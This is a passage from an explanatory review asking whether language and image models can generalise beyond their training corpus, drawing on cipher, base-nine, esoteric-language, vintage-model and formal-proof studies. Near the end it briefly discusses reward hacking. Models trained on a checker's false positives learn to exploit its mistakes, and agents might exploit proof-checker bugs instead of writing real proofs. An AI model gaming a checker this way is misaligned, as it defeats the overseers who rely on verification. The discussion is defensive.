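| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| As in the previous row, with sketches of the tested classes too | 44.3% |

Adding other styles to the training data considerably improved results on sketches. The added styles did not include sketches, but they did include clip art and quick drawings, which have something in common with them. Kempf and colleagues found that some styles contributed much more than others. Models trained on every style except quick drawings still failed on quick drawings.

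Adding sketches of other classes didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that if all the sketches in training show cats, chairs and boats, a model can learn that a sketch is always one of those, and will then call a sketch of a dog a cat. To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of things not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the other training images were all photographs, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when they included the other styles.

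The same model can therefore look much better or worse at combining style and content depending on the examples in its training data. Even its score of 36.9% was well below the 44.3% it reached after training on sketches of the tested classes.

### Common things and rare things

The training data must also cover the objects in a test. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", occurred in five training datasets. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate image-tagging model detected it. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

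Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} n.$$

Suppose $b$ is 10 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after training on 1,000 pictures of it. It would need 10,000 pictures to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the collections, so most did not have that many pictures.

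The pattern remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, so near-copies don't explain it. They also built a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, though the gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

These results are correlations, and rare things may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small brown snakes, while few things look like a goldfish. The same trend appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a different mix of concepts, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better experiment would add or remove training pictures of the same concept and measure how well the model then recognises it.

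Later work used similar counts to study combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on pictures of objects that never appeared together in the training data. CLIP's performance could be predicted from how often each object had appeared separately. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines how strongly two concepts were associated in training, using pointwise mutual information, the measure behind the circle of months. CLIP and larger models built on it were more accurate on strongly associated pairs. CLIP can therefore handle some new combinations, but it does better on familiar ones.

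### When a new element is not new to the model

A visible difference between training and test data, such as that between photographs and sketches, can be an unreliable sign that a test will be hard. Materials science provides an example. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on more than 700 tasks that looked like extrapolation. In a typical task, they removed every material containing magnesium from the training data and then used the model to predict the formation energies of the magnesium compounds, a measure of how stable they are.

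Most of the tasks were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from one database, the best neural network had an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees reached that score for 68%. Both received each element's basic properties, such as its position in the periodic table, so they could treat a missing element like its neighbours. A language model that read element names as text was usually the worst on these tasks.

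Li and colleagues then checked which test materials the training data covered. They plotted the network's embeddings of all the materials on a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. By this measure, the training data covered 76% of the magnesium compounds, although none of the training materials contained magnesium. When they left oxygen compounds out of the training data, 87% of those compounds fell outside the covered region, where the $R^2$ was close to 0, compared with above 0.9 for some of those inside.

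The same check undermined earlier researchers' well-known claim that the ability to handle materials with five or more elements emerges in large models trained only on simpler ones. The training data already covered 92% of the materials with five or more elements.

More training data could make predictions worse outside the region the data covered. When the training set excluded hydrogen, increasing it from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. The network became better at predicting other materials but increasingly overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds.

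This is some of the best evidence for the ceiling claim, with two reservations. The map comes from the network's own embeddings, so a material may seem uncovered because the network represents it badly, even if the data contains similar materials. Some of the failures were also less severe than an $R^2$ near 0 suggests. In one database, the network consistently predicted values that were too high for oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so it still ranked the compounds well.

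### What a test must establish about coverage

ImageNet-C, which includes blurred and grainy pictures, was out-of-distribution for models trained on clean ImageNet photographs. It may not be for models trained on images from the web, where such pictures are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should rarely occur online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

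They checked in several ways that these pictures were less like LAION than ImageNet-C is. For example, they compared the collections' embeddings using a standard measure on which 0 means no difference. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also took the models' lower accuracy as a sign that the new test was further from the training data. That argument is weaker because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Also, if a test only counts as new when models score badly on it, no model can ever do well on a new test.

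Comparing the models with people gives a better idea of how hard the task was. Nineteen volunteers classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory, choosing from 16 categories. The best models did as well as the best volunteers or better. This counts against the strict claim that models cannot generalise beyond their training data, since that data probably didn't include these distortions. However, the pictures showed ordinary ImageNet objects, and many of the models had trained on ImageNet photographs, so the content was already familiar to those models.

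Researchers also need to check that their method for finding similar training data works. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) flags a medical test image if its distance to the nearest image in a training collection is below a threshold. As a control, the researchers ran the method on 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs, and it flagged none of them. So the method doesn't flag everything, but this control is fairly easy because two chest X-rays of different patients look far more alike than a chest X-ray and a landscape. Medical images known to be absent from the training data would be a harder test.

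*OODBench* (2026) argues that for models trained on the open web, nobody can verify that a whole category of pictures is out-of-distribution. That is largely right when the training data is private, but when it is public, researchers can state in advance what is supposed to be new (the individual picture, the style, the object or the combination), remove it from the data and retrain the model. They should also leave in enough variety that the removal doesn't create a shortcut, as it did with Kempf and colleagues' sketches. The retrained CLIP models are much smaller than the best current image models, and outsiders usually lack both the data and the computing power to repeat the experiment on those.

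## Do language models do better on what their corpus contains more of?

Image models recognise a concept more reliably when more of their training pictures show it. If language models rely on regularities in their corpus, they should likewise be more accurate on tasks and answers that appear there more often. Text allows a stricter test than pictures, because researchers can write two tasks that follow the same rule but differ greatly in how common they are online. A model that had learned the rule itself should do about equally well on both.

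McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived three predictions from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is. They tested these predictions on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible, which is weaker than the ceiling claim.

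### One cipher with 25 settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. If we number the letters from 0 to 25 and call the shift $k$, then

$$\text{coded} = (\text{letter} + k) \bmod 26, \qquad \text{letter} = (\text{coded} - k) \bmod 26.$$

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, returning to A after Z. "Pear" becomes "qfbs" with a shift of 1 and "crne" with a shift of 13. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the shift, but some shifts are much more common than others. Members of web forums use 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. In C4, a public collection of web text, a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

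McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, encoded them with each of the 25 shifts and asked the models to decode them. The instructions named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every other shift. The 2% for a shift of 2 is hard to explain by difficulty, since GPT-4 did well with shifts of 1 and 3.

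GPT-4's performance doesn't match frequency perfectly. A shift of 13 is the most common in C4, but GPT-4 does better on two other shifts. C4 is also only a stand-in for OpenAI's private training data, which may contain more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
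| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "ay" to words | 39% | Translate into an invented version that adds "uv" | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that sorting backwards is not simply harder. C4 contains about as many mentions of ascending order as of descending order, but roughly 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order.

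### Why a likely answer can beat the right one

Only one answer to a cipher is correct, so it shouldn't matter whether that answer is a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why it does:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer}).$$

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would make no difference. But neural networks seldom assign anything a probability of exactly zero.

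One of the test sentences ended, oddly, with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead. A shift of 13 turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Suppose a model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own", and that "own" is 500 times as likely as "owl" at the end of this sentence. Multiplying these probabilities by the words' relative likelihoods, 1 and 500, gives 0.95 for "owl" and 25 for "own", so the model favours "own" by about 26 to 1. It would choose "owl" only if the 0.05 were below 0.0019.

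McCoy and colleagues made less likely versions of their sentences by replacing some words with implausible ones, then made others by also shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%.

With rare shifts, GPT-4 sometimes produced a well-known quotation that had nothing to do with the message. It decoded one sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of error, since a model that has learned little about how the input determines the answer must rely mostly on which answers are common.

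### Models trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter.

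o1 still did better when the correct answer was more likely. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse, and with less likely sentences it was better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. Even when its accuracy was equal, o1 wrote far more reasoning for the rare acronyms and shifts than for the common ones. A frequency effect can therefore go unnoticed when a model scores nearly 100% on a test.

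*Strategy-Induct* (2026), a more recent experiment with the cipher, also used older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B. It gave them instructions that a model had worked out from example questions. These instructions helped most with rare shifts, and the paper suggests this is because they spelled out what to do at the end of the alphabet. Some of the earlier failures on rare shifts may therefore have come from models not following the procedure carefully, which better instructions can partly correct.

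### Adding up in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea in *Reasoning or Reciting?* using 11 "counterfactual tasks", which are familiar tasks with their assumptions changed. These included Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

Their simplest task was addition in an unusual base. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 35 and 48 in base nine, we first add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. In base ten it would be 83.

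A model might fail such a test only because it had missed the instruction to use base nine. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked an easier question, such as which number comes after 28 (30 in base nine). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but it and the three other models still did worse on the counterfactual tasks than on the ordinary ones. On addition, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

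All the models were better at bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than at bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base ten but didn't close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

Wu and colleagues accept that some of the new tasks may be harder in themselves, such as those in base 11, which needs an extra digit, and that people might also do worse if they had to hurry. Most counterfactual scores were above chance, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Some of the skill therefore transferred, and Wu and colleagues didn't conclude that the models were only reciting.

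Later tests still found large gaps. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on a balanced set of problems and 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted known facts, where it tended to fall back on the facts it had memorised. That model is small by current standards, but *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger ones on open-ended questions about what would follow from an imagined change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. The study's questions have no single answer that a rule produces, so low scores on them are harder to attribute to frequency than errors in base nine are.

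### Programming in rare languages

The closest equivalent for 2026 models uses programming languages that hardly anyone writes in. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers. The best models solved all of them in Python but, even when given the full documentation, very few in "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as curiosities. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, which act on a row of memory cells.

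Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could therefore test their code any number of times before submitting it.

| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | Best model without agent tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
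|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 15.0% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 70.0% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 repositories, so the drop from 100% fits the prediction that models do better in more common languages. But these languages are also deliberately awkward, which could explain the drop too. Within the table, frequency predicts little, since Sonnet did worst in Brainfuck, the most common of the four. A cleaner test would compare two languages that are equally easy to write in but have different amounts of existing code.

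The strongest agents often wrote and debugged a Python program that output Brainfuck code, instead of writing the rare language directly. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. Generating the code from JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the agents needed a language they could already write well, but it didn't have to be Python.

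The corpus therefore still affects how these models solve a problem, but having few examples in the target language no longer prevents them from solving it. This counts against a version of the ceiling claim that defines coverage as the number of examples in the target language, because a model can solve the problem through another language that has many more.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

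A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't show which documents a model learned from. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change without retraining.

Suppose a model with one parameter is fitted to 100 measurements by least squares, so that the parameter is their average. If the average is 5 and one measurement is 9, removing that measurement and refitting gives 4.9596, a fall of 0.0404. We can estimate this fall without refitting. The measurement is 4 above the average and is one of 100, so removing it should lower the average by about 4/100, or 0.04.

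For a language model, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the log-probability of the model's answer, $f$. This list of effects is the gradient $\nabla f$.
2. Work out how giving a document $x$ slightly more weight in training would move each parameter. This depends on the gradient of the loss on that document, $\nabla L(x)$, and on how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place, which a table called the Hessian, $H$, records.
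3. Multiply the two lists together, parameter by parameter, and add up the results.

In symbols,

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x).$$

A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. The Hessian of a large model is too big to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored five million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

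Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions among the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger. They found the answers to reasoning questions there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Answers to some of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the five million documents, so the models could have relied on them but apparently didn't.

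A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Many of these documents explained the method, as a formula or as code. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for every slope question put to the larger model. Different factual questions, by contrast, mostly depended on different documents, and each answer usually depended more heavily on individual documents.

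These results suggest that a model's performance can depend more on how often a method appears in its corpus than on how often the answer does. A model could then solve a slope problem that nobody had written down. But GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 2 suggests that a model may apply a method reliably only with the numbers it usually appears with.

The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also tested only tasks on which the models were already at least 80% accurate, and did not trace the influence of the later training stages. In a separate check on fine-tuning data, removing the highest-scoring documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random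 documents, so the scores do identify data that affects accuracy.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental support. Language models that were first trained on abstract data generated by simple procedures later learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

If models learn methods from their corpus, they might be able to combine those methods in new ways by writing out the steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this works only for problems close to the training distribution.

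They trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying both to PEAR gives first CRNE and then RNEC. Each training example showed the intermediate string as well as the answer.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
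|---|---|---|---|
| Every pairing except moving the first letter twice | Moving the first letter twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Both operations, in one order | Both operations, in the other order | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the models followed the order they had learned and still reached the right answer, because the order makes no difference to the result. A model can therefore reach a wrong answer through correct steps, or a correct answer through incorrect steps. Researchers still disagree about how far this applies to large models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports growing doubt that the text a reasoning model writes for itself faithfully represents how it reaches its answers.

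Zhao and colleagues' models, trained on strings of four letters, also failed on strings of three or five. Fine-tuning on a proportion of about 0.015% of the missing kind of example quickly fixed their failure on new combinations of operations.

In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objected that the experiment used a transformer of about 600,000 parameters, far smaller than the models people use for reasoning. A later version of the paper partly answers this objection. It reports similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models, of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the letter strings.

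Size may not be the main problem, though. A corpus with two operations and a handful of pairings gives a network of any size little evidence that operations combine freely. Networks trained on SCAN commands failed on "jump twice" for a similar reason, and adding more verbs to the training data largely fixed this. The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a narrowly trained model generalise. It is much weaker evidence about models trained on a large and varied corpus, and o1's near-equal scores on common and rare acronyms suggest that writing out steps may help those models generalise.

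Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error under a distribution shift:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Once $\Delta$ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals $B$, so the limit rules nothing out. The theorem therefore guarantees good performance when the shift is small but doesn't predict failure when it is large.

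### When the test is in the corpus

The extreme case of a frequency effect is contamination, in which the corpus contains the test questions. A model may then score well by remembering the answers. Developers can search for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the corpus, but this misses paraphrases. A search for "A baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each. How much does she take?" would not find "Loaves cost £3. What does a baker earn from a dozen?" Ruis and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which such searches missed rephrased test questions that still affected models' scores.

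Researchers can estimate the effect by writing a new test that matches the old one. For example, GSM1k is a new set of problems in the style of GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. According to Sharma and Chopra, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. They also cite a study in which reordering the choices in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowered accuracy by up to 13%.

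With a gap of 8%, the models still keep most of their score, so contamination can't account for all of their success in school mathematics. But a new test like GSM1k only rules out help from copies of the old questions. The corpus will still contain many problems of the same type, which is why Wu and colleagues changed the rules of their tasks instead of just writing new examples.

### Does one unfamiliar test predict another?

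A model that does well on one unfamiliar task, such as arithmetic in base nine, might still fail on another, such as programming in Brainfuck. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one dataset. They then tested the models on seven other datasets at many points during training.

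Scores on different tests tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues adjusted each out-of-distribution score for the model's score on familiar data, much as effective robustness does for image models. They then checked whether a model that scored higher than expected on one test also did so on another.

There was no general pattern in the results. Scores on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A 30-billion-parameter version of OPT scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

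The study covers a single task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may be more consistent. The models may also have trained on the test sets. OLMo2's training data is public, but its size made it too difficult to search, and indirect checks were mostly inconclusive.

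## Can a model go beyond what its corpus describes?

When a language model correctly answers an unfamiliar question, a web page in its corpus might have contained the answer. One way to reduce this doubt is to train a model only on old text, so that anything invented later should be new to it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

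### Python for a reader from 1930

Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so programming is a good test of the ceiling claim. Levine and colleagues gave a series of these "vintage" models short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and an exercise counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on web text, which includes code, solved far more exercises, but the vintage models' results improved slowly and steadily with more training computation.

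Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit of an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text with a shift cipher, and the task was to write the decoding function. Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model, copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model that usually copies its examples and occasionally alters a character could also produce the correct program once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often talkie made this edit compared with equally small edits that don't work.

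The examples in the prompt also supplied all the Python that talkie needed, so the exercises tested whether a model trained on old prose can pick up a pattern in a new notation. Talkie could do this to a small extent.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie did worse on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

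Part of the remaining gap comes from transcription errors rather than from what the old texts describe. Every page went through text-recognition software, which makes many mistakes on old print. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A fairer twin would train on web text with similar errors added.

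Some later facts also got into the corpus through books misdated in catalogues and old books with modern introductions. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of the model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can produce some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even so, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the chat version produced an answer calling a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". These leaks are a bigger problem for tests of historical foresight than for the Python test, since a misdated history book is unlikely to contain Python code.

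Levine and colleagues introduced further modern influence into the chat version by using Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

Other vintage models include Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, for summer 2026, and estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

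### Results that nobody had written down

Talkie is small by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what larger models can do. The strongest AI systems of 2026 have been trained on far more text, which makes it harder to know what is new to them. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing these systems on problems that nobody has solved.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample that no corpus could have contained. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that take several numbers and return equally many. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the function is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial formula would then reverse the whole function. A mathematician can check a counterexample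 by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician had suggested the problem, and several more verified the answer.

Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November. It concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots,$$

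which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, including those where this sum has no finite value. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, every $s$ at which the function equals zero has real part ½. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the standard smooth estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 here.

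*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and chose the full-scale setting to try them in. From then on, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me".

The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov that solves an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on counting how many times a polynomial's roots repeat. For example, $(x-2)^3$ has the root 2 three times. Differentiation reveals these repetitions, but it has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof replaces repetition with a chain of theta lifts, an established method of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed using $\sqrt X$ lifts for a sum over $X$ numbers, so a sum over a million numbers would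 use 1,000.

The result was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independent checkers had also accepted every step.

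People had therefore supplied the problem, the earlier mathematics, the starting ideas and the choice of setting, while Claude supplied much of the argument. The checkers verified it, which human readers could not have done in a day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The contribution of search is clearer in an earlier attempt on the same problem. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result on the proportion of the zeros that obey it. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the result, and Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version.

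OpenAI relied on search at a much larger scale for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof addressed whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. According to Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, about 10,000 software agents worked on it for 88 hours. They produced 166 pages of argument and 616,000 lines of Lean.

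These results refute the strict version of the ceiling claim, since each is correct and no corpus contained it. The proofs do follow logically from axioms and definitions that people had written down, but so does every other theorem, including those that nobody will ever find. If a corpus "describes" everything that follows from it, the ceiling claim no longer excludes anything in mathematics.

### How a checker adds information

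Next-word prediction rewards a model for imitating what people wrote, while reinforcement learning can reward it for being right. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The attempts are new training data, and some contain reasoning that nobody has written down.

For example, suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The corpus may not mention the number at all. If a model proposes 1,000 pairs and only 83 and 97 pass the check, multiplication has picked out one candidate in 1,000. In general, learning which candidate is correct, when each had a probability $p$ of being right, provides

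$$-\log_2 p$$

bits of information, or about 10 bits here. That information comes from the rules of arithmetic. The model contributes by making good candidates common enough to find, which is where its corpus matters.

Search can also improve the examples before the model trains on them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and trained only on games against itself. At each turn, its network suggested moves and a search looked several moves ahead, which usually gave a better choice than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict who would win. The improved network then made the next search better. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee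 Sedol. Although it used no human games, the rules of Go determined the winner of every game it trained on.

A related argument appears in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They define the inputs within reach of a model as those that it could handle, with an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$, after some practical adjustment of its parameters:

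$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{x : \text{some feasible } \theta' \text{ has } \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)] \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Yesterday's news is outside this set if none of the data used for the adjustment mentions it. Wang and colleagues argue that exact arithmetic on very long numbers is also outside it, because of limited precision. A model that can consult a document or run a calculator can handle both. They accept that this is true almost by definition, but it shows that the ceiling claim is right about one thing: parameters can't store a fact that neither the training data nor anything else supplied. A checker is one possible source besides the training data.

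The checker has to be extremely reliable, though. Suppose one attempt in a million is a correct proof, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 10,000. About 100 of every 101 accepted attempts will then be wrong, and training on them will teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how this worry affected Lean. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but responded by building a checker with its own proof of correctness. That checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

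A checker also confirms only what people give it to check. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluids does not correspond to the 166-page written argument released with it. A correct Lean proof would therefore not show that the written argument is correct.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

It is less clear what reinforcement learning does to the model itself. It might add abilities, or it might only make the model use more reliably those it acquired from its corpus. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

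$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

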